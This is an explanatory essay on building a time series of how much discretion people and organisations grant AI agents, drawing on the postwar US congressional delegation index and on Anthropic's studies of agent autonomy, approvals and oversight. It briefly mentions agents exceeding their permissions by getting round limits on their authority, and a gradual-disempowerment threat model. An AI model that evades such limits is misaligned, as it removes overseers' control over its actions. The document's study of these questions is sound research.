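# Measuring how much discretion a society grants to AI agents over time

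## What would a measure of society-wide delegation to AI measure?

Delegation is the transfer of authority to decide or act from one party, the principal, to another, the agent. A parliament delegates when it tells a ministry to set safety standards for cars, and a landlord delegates when she hires a firm to find tenants. People and organisations now also delegate to AI agents, software that can run code, send messages or spend money for them. A measure of society-wide delegation to AI would quantify how much discretion people and organisations together give their AI agents over time.

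The idea has a precedent in political science. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran scored how much discretion major US laws gave to executive agencies and plotted the yearly average from 1947 to 1992. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a series for AI agents. Several research groups have measured related quantities, but the differences matter because agents' capabilities may grow quickly while what people authorise them to do barely changes.

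### Principals, agents and discretion

Suppose a traveller, the principal, tells an AI agent to book the 9:40 flight to Lisbon on 4 May, in economy, with a particular card. The agent has authority to spend her money, but it has almost nothing to decide except perhaps the seat. Now suppose she tells the same agent to arrange four days in Lisbon in May for under €1,200. The agent picks the dates, the airline and the hotel, and decides whether a refundable ticket is worth the extra money. The software and the card are the same, but the agent has more discretion. Discretion here means "the leeway conferred to an agent to accomplish a delegation mandate", a phrase that *Where does implementation lie?*, a study of delegation in the European Union, takes from the political scientist da Conceição-Heldt.

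Constraints, such as the budget, narrow that leeway. The traveller could also rule out overnight connections, or require the agent to show her three itineraries and wait for her to approve one before it pays. With the approval step, the agent still searches and compares, but the traveller makes the final choice. Legislatures constrain agencies in much the same way, by limiting their flexibility in advance and writing procedural requirements into law. Discretion is therefore what the principal delegates minus the constraints on its use, and a score has to account for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the named flight might score close to 0, the trip within a budget 0.6, and the same trip with an approval step 0.3. These values are illustrative, and two scorers would need written rules to arrive at the same ones.

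The term "AI agent" also needs a definition, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the field has no standard one. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. Both definitions require independence, so a count based on them would tend to leave out the most tightly controlled systems and overstate the average level of discretion. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own usage data, defines an agent more plainly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. This definition correctly includes the agent that books a named flight, which would score near zero.

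The measure should score deployments. A deployment is one AI agent that a person or organisation sets up for a purpose, with given instructions, tools and permissions. Scoring models would not work, because the same model may book a flight that one customer has chosen and run another customer's purchasing department.

A measure built on deployments covers only the authority to act, so it leaves out advice. Someone who asks a chatbot which pension to choose, and then follows its recommendation, has not authorised it to do anything. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), a research agenda, asks when such consultation becomes delegation, and suggests looking at whether people search less, spend less time weighing options, seek fewer second opinions, or become less willing to justify the decision in their own words. People may hand over a lot of discretion this way, but they grant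 no permission that could be scored, so it would need a separate measure.

### What principals grant, what agents can do, and what agents do

An agent's discretion depends on its principal's choices as well as on its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with an example in which the agent's model, tools and task (explaining the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) stay the same and only the user's role changes. As an operator, the user plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports when she asks. As a collaborator, she edits a plan the agent has drafted and keeps some of the work, such as the data analysis. As a consultant, she gives her preferences when asked while the agent plans and carries out the project; she can pause it or request changes, but may have no means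 of taking over. She is less involved still in two further roles, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

They define autonomy as how far a designer intends the agent to operate without its user's involvement, which overlaps with discretion but isn't the same. In one of their examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator does a high volume of sums in the background, unsupervised. It is highly autonomous but has almost no discretion, because it has nothing to choose. A scorer who looked only at supervision would rate its discretion far too high, so scorers also have to consider the breadth of the task and the agent's tools.

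Some evidence suggests that the discretion people grant AI agents lags behind the agents' capability. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) reached about 45 minutes in early January 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic takes the two figures as a sign that users give models less latitude than the models can handle. The inference is plausible but loose because, as Anthropic points out, the first figure is the model's running time and the second is a person's working time. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure the size of the gap.

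Agents may also use more or less of the latitude they are given. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do, what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, what code to write), and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

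Those percentages measure the discretion agents exercised, not the discretion users had permitted. A user who lets an agent do anything it likes within a folder may still plan every step herself, and an agent with wide permissions may keep stopping to ask. An agent can also exceed its permissions by getting around a limit on its authority. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes tracking the decisions that developers of the most advanced models hand to their own agents, includes such failures among the things to track.

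For a society-wide series, discretion granted is the better thing to measure because principals decide it, and a scorer can read it from instructions, tools and permissions before the agent acts. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* similarly scores an agent's orchestration code, the program used to run it. Inspecting the code avoids the cost and risk of running the agent and observing it.

The weakness of this approach is that some constraints exist only on paper. If a manager has to approve every payment but approves them all unread, a scorer will record a tight constraint even though the agent in effect decides. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests testing for this by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the agent's ordinary ones and counting the share that the human staff override. Without some such check, at least on a sample of deployments, a time series would understate delegation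 wherever approval has become routine, and the error would grow as people came to trust their agents more.

### Why anyone would want the sum

A single grant of authority to an AI agent seldom looks important. For example, a shop might let an agent approve refunds under €50 because checking each request costs more than it saves. But if ten thousand shops do the same, whether customers get small refunds depends largely on agents' judgement, and no shop could learn this from its own records.

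Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small shifts like this one, each with a sensible local reason, while the AI systems do what their users ask. They contrast this with the abrupt takeover that the AI safety literature more often discusses. Their proposed metrics include the share of corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. A rise in total delegated discretion would not by itself prove a loss of influence, since principals may keep the power to take back the discretion they grant.

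### Average, total and share

"The sum" can mean several quantities, and they need not move together. Write $d_i$ for the discretion score of deployment $i$, and $w_i$ for its stake weight, a number for how much that deployment counts. With $N$ deployments:

- the average is the mean discretion per deployment, $\frac{1}{N}\sum d_i$;
- the total is the weighted sum over all deployments, $T = \sum w_i d_i$;
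- the share is $T/(T+H)$, where $H$ is the discretion that humans hold, on the same scale and with the same kind of weights.

In a hypothetical small economy, every deployment has a weight of 1. In the first year, a hundred firms let agents run their purchasing, and each deployment scores 0.6. In the second year, those firms change nothing, and nine hundred other organisations set up simple booking agents that score 0.2 each. Human discretion is 940 units in both years.

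| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Total | 60 | 240 |
| Share | 6% | 20% |

The average has fallen by more than half and the total has quadrupled, although no principal has tightened or loosened any grant. A newspaper could truthfully report either that agents now get less discretion or that they hold four times as much. Epstein and O'Halloran's series was an average, which measured how freely Congress delegated when it passed a major law. An average for AI agents would likewise measure how freely a typical principal delegates. It would be a poor guide to how much agents decide in total, because the number of deployments, unlike the number of major laws, can multiply within a year.

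The share most closely matches the concern about who decides, but it is the hardest of the three to compute. Suppose that in the second year human discretion had also grown, to 3,760 units, because the economy had expanded and people had more to decide. The total for agents would still have quadrupled, but their share would have stayed at 6%. To distinguish this case from one in which only the agents' discretion grew, somebody would have to score the discretion of human employees, officials and consumers on the same scale, which is much more work than scoring the agents alone.

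### Flow and stock

Each of these quantities also needs a time frame. The flow is the discretion that principals newly grant in a period, and the stock is all the discretion in force at a given moment. For laws, the two are closely related, because laws usually stay in force until a legislature repeals them, so each year's enactments add to the stock. AI agents are different because many grants of discretion to them expire within minutes.

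If grants begin and end at a steady rate, the stock equals the flow multiplied by the average time a grant lasts. For example, 10,000 errands a day, each with a score of 0.3, make a flow of 3,000 units a day. If each errand lasts fifteen minutes, or 1/96 of a day, the stock at any moment is about 31 units. Roughly a hundred agents with the same score, set up years ago and never switched off, would make up the same stock with a flow of zero.

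Both numbers are correct, but each leaves something out. The flow would miss the old standing agents, even if they still approved payments every hour. The errands would look trivial in the stock, even though they involve ten thousand separate handovers a day. Any published figure would have to be labelled as a stock or a flow, and a series that switched between them partway through would be useless for tracking change.

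### The nearest existing measures

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) comes closest so far to providing a society-wide number. It estimates that tasks workers could hand to AI agents at least in part take up 35.2% of working time worldwide, while tasks they could hand over in full take up only 2.5%. Two language models rated 18,796 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, on four levels from "no meaningful role" to "full delegation". The paper then matched the tasks to an international classification of jobs and weighted them by employment in 146 countries.

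The raters judged what was technically feasible with the agents publicly available in October 2026, so the result is an estimate of capability at one date. The paper calls it an upper bound on delegation. It also reports a correlation of 0.86 between delegability and observed use of Claude across 101 countries. Countries with more delegable work therefore tend to use Claude more, but the index cannot stand in for how much authority people there have actually given to agents.

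Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, study something closer to a grant of discretion. They distinguish what AI could do, what available tools make usable, what workers use, and what workers have delegated. To measure delegation, they use "skill files", the written instructions with which people configure agents for particular jobs. They collected about 888,000 of these files from public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and computed how closely the files' descriptions resemble O\*NET task statements. Writing a skill file takes deliberate effort, so it is better evidence of delegation than a line in a chat log.

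But their index averages the resemblance over all the files. If people published ten times as many files with the same mix of subjects, the index would not change, so calculating it each year would detect changes in what people delegate but miss growth in how much they delegate. Lee and colleagues intend it for comparing occupations, not as an absolute scale. It also correlates more strongly with a measure of technical capability (0.56) than with one of observed use (0.26), which they take as a sign that, at this early stage, the index captures agents' potential to take over work.

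Anthropic used its model to rate nearly a million individual actions by agents at work for autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. Small, well-defined jobs such as restaurant reservations scored 3 to 4, and sorting customer service requests scored above 6. But the data cover only Anthropic's models, and the company cannot see whether a customer's staff review the work afterwards.

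*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes directly recording what companies let their AI agents decide. The record would cover which decisions a company reserves for humans and how much computing power its agents may allocate to experiments at their own discretion. Computing power has a natural unit, so one could add it up across companies and compare it between years. But the measure would cover only the research inside a few firms.

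## How was the postwar series on delegation to US agencies built, and what did it show?

In the 1990s, American lawyers and political scientists debated whether Congress had given away too much of its power. Critics such as the legal scholar David Schoenbrod claimed that legislators avoided accountability by leaving hard policy choices to executive agencies. Some wanted the courts to revive the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on how far Congress may hand over its power to make law. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, tested the critics' view by scoring laws. If the critics were right, major laws should give agencies wide authority with few conditions, and that authority should grow over time.

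Laws differ in how much they leave agencies to decide. In *Delegating Powers*, their book on the same laws, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) cite the Clean Air Act of 1970 as an example of a broad mandate. It required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what "best" meant. When Congress raised Social Security benefits in 1973, it set the increase at exactly 11%, so officials had no say in the amount.

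### Which laws

The sample came from a list of important postwar laws that the political scientist David Mayhew compiled for his book *Divided We Govern* (1991). Mayhew started with laws that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported in their year-end reviews of Congress, then added laws that historians and other observers later judged to be of lasting importance. His list had 267 entries for 1947 to 1990. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of 1991 and 1992. They removed treaties, constitutional amendments and any law that *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that reports on Congress, had not summarized in enough detail. That left 257 laws, or between five and six a year.

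Mayhew's retrospective search stopped in the early 1980s because the books he relied on did not yet cover later laws. After that, the list included only laws that were considered important when they passed. The laws missing for this reason could have scored high or low, so the direction of any bias is unclear. But the change is a concern because it came in the 1980s, when the series recorded its lower scores.

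### How a law gets its score

The two authors worked from the *Congressional Quarterly* summaries. For each law, they counted the major provisions and then the provisions that gave the executive branch discretionary authority. The delegation ratio, $r$, is the second count divided by the first. An average law had about 45 major provisions, of which 11.5 delegated authority, but laws ranged from one provision to 674.

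They also checked each law for fourteen kinds of procedural constraint, chosen after reviewing the research on congressional oversight and the laws themselves.

| Constraint | What the scorer looks for | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | The agency must follow procedures stricter than those of general administrative law | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | The agency must report on its rulemaking | 55% |
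| Time limits | The authority expires after a fixed period | 50% |
| Spending limits | The law caps what the agency may allocate to an activity | 50% |
| Exemptions | Some group or product escapes regulation for a time | 46% |
| Appointment limits | The law restricts executive appointments beyond requiring the Senate's consent | 32% |
| Consultation | The agency must consult someone before it acts | 29% |
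| Appeals | People whom a decision harms can appeal through a procedure in the law | 26% |
| Compensations | A group, industry or state gets extra time or another concession | 16% |
| Legislative veto | Congress can block a regulation afterwards | 13% |
| Legislative approval | A decision takes effect only if Congress approves it | 12% |
| Public hearings | The agency must hold them | 12% |
| Executive approval | Another agency or the President must approve a decision | 11% |
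| Direct oversight | An outside body reviews the agency's work, for instance through an audit | 7% |

The constraint share, $s$, is the number of kinds present in a law divided by fourteen. An average law had a little over four of them. The discretion score then takes the delegation ratio and reduces it in proportion to the constraint share:

$$d = r - rs = r(1-s)$$

For example, a law might have 40 provisions, 12 of which delegate, and 5 of the 14 kinds of constraint. Its delegation ratio $r$ is 12/40, or 0.30, and its constraint share $s$ is 5/14, or about 0.36. Its discretion score is $r(1 - s)$, which is 0.30 × 0.64, or about 0.19. Subtracting $s$ directly from $r$ would give −0.06, but an amount of discretion can't be negative. Multiplying $s$ by $r$ before subtracting keeps every score between 0 and 1.

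If Congress adds a sixth kind of constraint to the example law, such as a public hearing, $d$ falls to 0.17. Adding a second consultation requirement to a law that already has one leaves $d$ unchanged. If Congress instead adds twenty provisions that settle details of some other programme and delegate nothing, the delegation ratio drops to 12/60, or 0.20, and $d$ to 0.13, although the agency keeps every power it had. The index therefore measures what proportion of a law Congress left to the executive, not how much power the executive received.

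The formula also treats all constraints as equally tight. A duty to file reports lowers the score by as much as a rule that nothing takes effect until Congress approves it. Provisions count equally as well, whatever is at stake. In 1988 Congress let an independent commission choose which military bases to close, and its list would take effect unless Congress voted it down. The commission recommended closing 86 bases. If a summary listed that power as a single provision, the power would count no more in $r$ than permission to design a form.

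Some of the scoring depended on judgement. *Data and Postwar Trends* (2009), the online edition of the book's chapter on the index, acknowledges this and explains that the two authors wrote systematic coding rules to limit subjectivity.

### What the scores showed

The mean delegation ratio was 0.28, the mean constraint share 0.31 and the mean discretion score 0.18. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and only nine had a discretion score above 0.5. Scores were low mainly because the laws delegated little, rather than because of constraints, since only 31 of the 257 laws had a delegation ratio of 0.5 or more. Delegation fell far short of the wholesale surrender that the critics had described.

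Most of the laws without delegation were about money, such as tax acts, increases in Social Security benefits and changes to the minimum wage. A few were very short. The act that made Martin Luther King's birthday a public holiday had one provision. But the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 had 80 major provisions and, by this count, left the executive nothing to decide. The highest-scoring laws dealt with health, the environment and defence. The Health Research Facilities Amendments of 1965 scored 0.93, and the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969, on the military draft, scored 1.00.

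Epstein and O'Halloran explain the pattern by what legislators stand to gain. Tax law lets legislators grant favours to particular companies and industries, so they make the effort to write it themselves. They are better off leaving airline safety to an agency, because it requires expertise they lack and brings them little credit when planes land safely but a great deal of blame when one crashes.

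The three means don't quite fit together. Putting the average ratio and the average constraint share into the formula gives 0.284 × 0.690, or 0.196, but the actual mean score was 0.183. The gap arises because $r$ and $s$ tend to rise together from law to law:

$$\bar{d} = \bar{r}(1-\bar{s}) - \operatorname{cov}(r,s)$$

Here the covariance must be about 0.013, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.33 given how widely the two measures vary. Laws that delegated more also tended to contain more kinds of constraint. Some of this may be trivial, since Congress has little reason to constrain an agency to which it has given no authority. But it matters for a similar series on AI agents, because people may well put more checks on the agents to which they give the most authority. Multiplying two published averages would then overstate average discretion, so the scorer has to calculate $d$ for each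 deployment before averaging.

### The trend from 1947 to 1992

The yearly average level of discretion varied a lot. It was higher in the 1960s, when Congress passed the social programmes of Lyndon Johnson's Great Society, and lower in the 1980s. Epstein and O'Halloran fitted a trend line to the whole period, and it slopes downwards.

When they separated the two components, they found that the delegation ratio had stayed fairly constant while constraints had increased. Congress left about the same proportion of provisions to the executive in the 1980s as in the 1950s, but attached more conditions. They suggest that as government did more, a fixed number of legislators found it harder to oversee it all, so they wrote appeals, hearings and consultations into law to bring in courts, interest groups and other parts of the executive to help.

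The graph may also help explain why scholars had disagreed for so long, since each side's view suited the laws of its time. Theodore Lowi, who warned that Congress was abdicating, formed his view in the late 1960s, when discretion was high. By the late 1980s, researchers were writing about how carefully Congress limited what it delegated.

Party politics accounts for some of the decline. Other things being equal, a law scored about 0.04 lower when the President's party did not control both chambers of Congress, a sizeable difference when the mean is 0.18. The President's party lacked that control throughout the Reagan and Bush presidencies. But discretion was also unusually low under Jimmy Carter, whose party controlled both chambers, so party control can't explain the whole decline.

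With so few laws a year, a single law can change the yearly average a lot. If all six laws in a year score 0.15, replacing one with a law like the Selective Service amendments, which scored 1.00, nearly doubles the average to 0.29. The average also depends on which subjects came up that year. Two tax acts and a set of Social Security amendments, all from 1950, are among the 25 laws with no delegation. In 1963 Congress passed two health acts that scored 0.64 and 0.79. Comparing those two years would partly mean comparing tax law with health law, even if Congress treated each subject the same way throughout. The long decline is more credible than any single peak or dip, but the yearly averages alone can't show whether Congress changed how much it delegated on a given subject or which subjects it legislated on.

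### Did agencies receive less power?

For each year, the series covers only that year's new major laws, and it counts each law once, whatever its length or importance. A fall in the average score would therefore not necessarily mean that agencies had lost power.

The mean counts each law once, so the public holiday law, with one provision, has the same influence as the tax act with 80. On average, 28.4% of a law's provisions delegate, but the share is 25.6% when the provisions of all 257 laws are pooled. Longer laws evidently delegated a slightly smaller share of their provisions.

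The length of laws matters far more for the total discretion that Congress grants in a year, which depends on the number of laws, the number of provisions in each and the discretion score. Suppose the average score falls from 0.20 to 0.15 while the number of laws stays the same. If the average law grows from 40 provisions to 53, the total barely changes. If it grows to 80, the total rises by half. Epstein and O'Halloran also plot the average number of major provisions per law for each Congress, and judging the total requires combining that series with the one on discretion. Because the delegation ratio stayed roughly level, growth in the number of provisions would mean that a typical law contained more grants of authority, even as its discretion score fell.

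Agencies also hold powers that Congress granted earlier and has not repealed. Gordon's *Nondelegation* (2019) puts the United States Code, the compilation of federal statutes, at about 22 million words and agency regulations at more than 103 million. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A database to track the administrative state like never before* reports more than 56,000 delegations across the Code of Federal Regulations and classes 37% of them as general grants of power. The foundation campaigns against broad delegation, so its distinction between "general" and "specific" grants warrants some caution.

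For comparison, the 257 laws in the postwar series contain just under 3,000 delegating provisions. The two counts use different units, so their ratio is meaningless, but the gap suggests how much authority a series of major new laws leaves out. The stock of delegated power could have grown every year, even in the years with the lowest averages.

### Reading the full text of the laws

*Congressional Quarterly* wrote its summaries for people who follow politics, so it had no reason to mention every minor power given to an agency. Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, examined the laws themselves. They searched the text of significant federal laws from 1947 to 2016 and used a database of agencies' regulatory activity to identify delegation. More than 99% of the laws delegated some authority. In the original series, 25 laws, almost 10% of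 the sample, had no delegation.

The *Online Appendices* to their study show where the difference comes from. Epstein and O'Halloran's table lists the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which took effect in the early 1970s, among the laws with no executive discretion. The act fixed the exact wording of the warning on cigarette packets and banned broadcast advertising from a set date, but it also let the Federal Trade Commission issue rules on other tobacco advertising after July 1971, provided that the agency notified Congress. Tax laws contain similar clauses. The Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950, another law originally scored as giving no discretion, provides that "The Secretary shall prescribe such regulations as he may deem necessary" to apply one of its subparagraphs.

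These findings change the yes-or-no answer for about a tenth of the laws, but they would hardly affect the graded index. The original summary of the Tax Reform Act of 1969 had 136 major provisions, three of which delegated, a ratio of 0.02. If all 25 laws scored zero really had ratios of about 0.02, the mean discretion score would rise by at most 0.002. Reading the full texts of the other 232 laws would presumably also turn up further powers, along with many more provisions of every kind, and the combined effect on the average is harder to guess.

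A worse problem for a time series is that the yes-or-no measure has almost no room to rise if nearly every law delegates something at the start of the period, even if later laws delegate much more. An annual survey asking companies whether they used any AI agents would have the same problem once almost all of them did. Clouser McCann and Shipan did find that the number of agencies receiving authority in each law increased. This doesn't show whether Congress delegated more authority in total, because a single broad power can give an agency more authority than many narrow ones combined.

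According to the *Online Appendices*, Epstein and O'Halloran classified the Selective Service amendments of 1969 and a 1961 appropriation for an inter-American aid programme as non-delegating, but their own article gives both laws the maximum score of 1.00. Setting both scores to zero would lower the mean for the whole period only from 0.183 to about 0.175. In a year with six laws, however, changing one law's score from 1.00 to zero would lower that year's average by 0.17, which is nearly as large as the whole-period mean.

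### Longer laws and the count of constraints

The finding that constraints rose also has a weakness. *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) examined how well the constraint share works in studies of the EU, which use twelve kinds of constraint but otherwise follow the same method. The paper compared the constraint share with an alternative measure, the number of times a law uses any constraint divided by its number of major provisions.

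A directive can score high on one measure and low on the other. Directive 2013/36 contains seven of the twelve kinds of constraint on national authorities, so its constraint share is 0.58, the highest in the data. But those constraints appear only 22 times in its 551 provisions, so its score on the frequency measure is 0.04, which is below average. The reverse is true of two short directives on the qualifications of nurses and midwives. They are full of detailed rules, such as minimum hours of training, but all the rules are of one kind, so their constraint share is only 0.08, while their frequency scores are 0.36 to 0.38.

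Much of the disagreement between the constraint share and the frequency measure comes from the length of laws. A long law has more provisions in which a new kind of constraint can appear, and the constraint share counts each kind in full after one appearance. In the EU data, the amount by which the constraint share exceeds the frequency measure correlates with the number of provisions in a law, at 0.66 for constraints on national authorities and 0.59 for constraints on the European Commission, the EU's executive. Franchino and colleagues therefore think that the constraint share tends to overstate control in long laws.

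If major US laws became longer after the war, the constraint share would probably have risen, and the discretion score fallen, even if Congress had attached conditions to each grant of power just as often as before. The postwar series shows a steady delegation ratio with rising constraints, which is the pattern one would expect from either longer laws or tighter control. To tell the two apart, one would have to compare laws of similar length from different decades, or recount the constraints by frequency.

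The frequency measure suits constraints that apply to only one power, but it can understate those that apply to a whole law. For example, an EU regulation on development aid expired in 2020, and that single time limit ended every power the regulation had granted. Counting the limit once among hundreds of provisions would make it look negligible. An index for AI agents would face the same problem, because a cap on total spending restricts everything an agent buys, while a rule that a manager must approve refunds restricts only refunds.

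### From hundreds of laws to thousands

Hand-coding limits most of these studies to major laws. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, tried to remove this limit by training a program to imitate human coders, and they applied it to all EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. They trained it on 158 laws that Fabio Franchino had coded by hand. The program learned which words tend to appear in provisions that delegate or constrain, and marked a new provision as delegating if it estimated the probability of delegation at above 50%.

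*Understanding delegation through machine learning* split the 158 laws into 8,417 pieces, which affected the results before any machine learning took place. According to its *Supplementary Materials*, 15.4% of the pieces delegated authority to member states and 6.3% to the Commission. Both figures were lower than Franchino's because he counted whole articles, while the paper also split articles into sub-articles. For example, if three of ten articles delegate, the ratio is 30%. If the same ten articles are split into forty sub-articles, of which five delegate, the ratio falls to 12.5%, even though the law is the same. A series that switched from articles to sub-articles partway through would therefore show a false drop in delegation.

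The program recognised delegation fairly well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its hits that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.73 for member states and 0.75 for the Commission, where 1 is perfect. Constraints were harder to recognise, partly because some are so rare. Only one of the 8,417 pieces required a public hearing from a member state. The researchers therefore used eight constraint classifiers for each type of executive, but still divided by twelve to get the constraint share. The estimated share can therefore never exceed two thirds, and the discretion score can never fall below a third of the delegation ratio, however tightly a law constrains the executive. Franchino and colleagues judged that five of the sixteen classifiers performed well, three were middling at best and eight were poor.

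The age of the training laws, which ended in 1993, seems to have been a further problem. Franchino and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 276 major laws from 1985 to 2016, which Marta Migliorati had coded by hand for *Where does implementation lie?*. The number of constraints the classifiers found in each law correlated at only 0.47 with her count for national authorities and 0.30 with her count for the Commission. Franchino and colleagues suggest that a program trained on older laws may do badly on newer ones. That would be a serious flaw in a time series, since the error would grow towards the present.

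Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2021) instead analysed the grammar of each sentence in the laws of US states. Bocconi University's *Machine Learning Helps Us Understand Legislative Texts* contrasts this method with trained classifiers, which first have to learn a qualified researcher's coding technique. Grammar helps distinguish sentences that word counts easily confuse. For example, "The Commission shall decide after consulting the member state" and "the member state shall decide after consulting the Commission" contain nearly the same words but constrain different parties.

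Franchino and colleagues built a program of this type for EU law and compared its yearly averages with Migliorati's hand-coded ones for the same 276 laws. For constraints on the Commission, the program's averages were higher but rose and fell with the hand-coded ones. For constraints on member states, the two series moved together until 2005, after which the program's average rose while the hand-coded average stayed almost flat.

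The authors suspect that the two series differ because of a coding rule. Many provisions say that member states "shall" do something. Migliorati counted such a sentence as a constraint only when detailed rules followed, whereas the program also counted more general sentences. The program's series shows the EU constraining its members more tightly after 2005, and the hand-coded series does not. The hand-coded series is probably the better guide here, because a general instruction to achieve some goal may leave a government free to choose how. If nobody had coded the later laws by hand, the program's clear upward trend would have shown no sign of error.

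Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026) extended the coverage again in *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts*, which ran a grammar-based program over more than 600,000 sentences from 9,319 EU laws of 1958 to 2019. They report that the program agreed very well with human annotators and did better than transformer models, the type of neural network behind current language models. In *Delegating Regulation*, O'Halloran combines hand-coding with automated text analysis to study EU financial law since 1964.

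Covering more laws makes a series more representative, but it also changes what the average describes. Suppose a legislature passes six major laws a year, with an average discretion score of 0.30, and 94 routine laws that score 0.05. The average over all 100 is 0.065. If the average score for major laws then doubles to 0.60, the overall average rises only to 0.083, and a reader of the full series could easily miss the change. A series restricted to major laws would show the change clearly but miss any change in the routine laws.

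## What do existing records show about the discretion given to AI agents?

Epstein and O'Halloran could measure how much discretion Congress gave to executive agencies because every law is public. People who set up AI agents rarely publish their agents' instructions and permissions, so most of the evidence comes from AI companies that study their own logs. Most of these companies' figures describe what agents did or how much people used them, though a few describe what people allowed agents to do.

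### Permissions and approvals

The clearest record of granted discretion comes from Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but they can turn on full auto-approval. In its February 2026 study of agents in practice, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 prior sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in more than 40%.

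These figures compare beginners with experienced users, so they can't show whether users as a whole are loosening control. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Even if experience does make people more permissive, average permissiveness can fall when many beginners join, without anyone becoming stricter.

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise in other ways. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the user's prompt until Claude stops working.) Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, though they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. A scorer who looked only at the approval setting would overstate how much discretion some users grant. But the ability to interrupt constrains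 the agent only when someone is watching, and the settings don't record whether anyone is.

Anthropic has less information about the agents that other companies build on its models. It sees their tool calls when these pass through its API, the interface that connects customers' software to Claude. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code, searching a database or sending a message. Anthropic had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, using the instructions and conversation around each one. Claude estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

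The estimates of human involvement are probably too high. When the researchers checked a selection by hand, Claude's judgments that no human was involved were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. An agent that moderates customers' messages, for example, handles a lot of human text without any human directing it. Anthropic also can't see reviews that a customer's staff carry out later, and missing these would lower the estimates. "Involved" is also a broad category. A clerk who must approve every payment constrains an agent far more than a clerk who answers its occasional questions.

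Some products decide for their users when an agent needs approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the technical and safety features of agents on the market, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive operations. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, proceeds without such approval once the user has started it. The index puts Comet at levels 4 to 5 for autonomy, the highest rating it gives. Researchers could repeat such a catalogue every year without access to anyone's logs. But it scores products, so one with a hundred users counts as much as one with ten million, and it can't capture the limits that each user adds.

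### How much agents decide

Besides autonomy, Claude rated the risk of the tool calls, from 1 if a mistake would have no consequences to 10 if it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic grouped similar actions and published the average ratings for each group. Retrieving patients' medical records for a user scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Automated checks on whether a computer system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

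Like the calculator agent described earlier, an agent that runs such checks works alone but probably has little to decide, so its discretion score would be low. Claude also rated the actions without fixed criteria for each level. Anthropic therefore recommends using the ratings to compare actions and warns against reading much into any single score.

Claude classed only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is a share of actions, so it doesn't show how many agents took an irreversible one. If every agent made 124 searches and calculations and then sent one payment that nobody could recall, irreversible actions would still make up only 0.8% of the total, even though every agent had taken one. Nearly half of all tool calls were for software engineering, but coding agents edit and test files repeatedly, so their share of tool calls is larger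 than their share of agents. A sampling design has to correct for this.

Claude Code provides more complete records, because Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end. One measure of autonomy in these sessions is the length of a turn. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, exceeded by one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic offers two explanations for the decline. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

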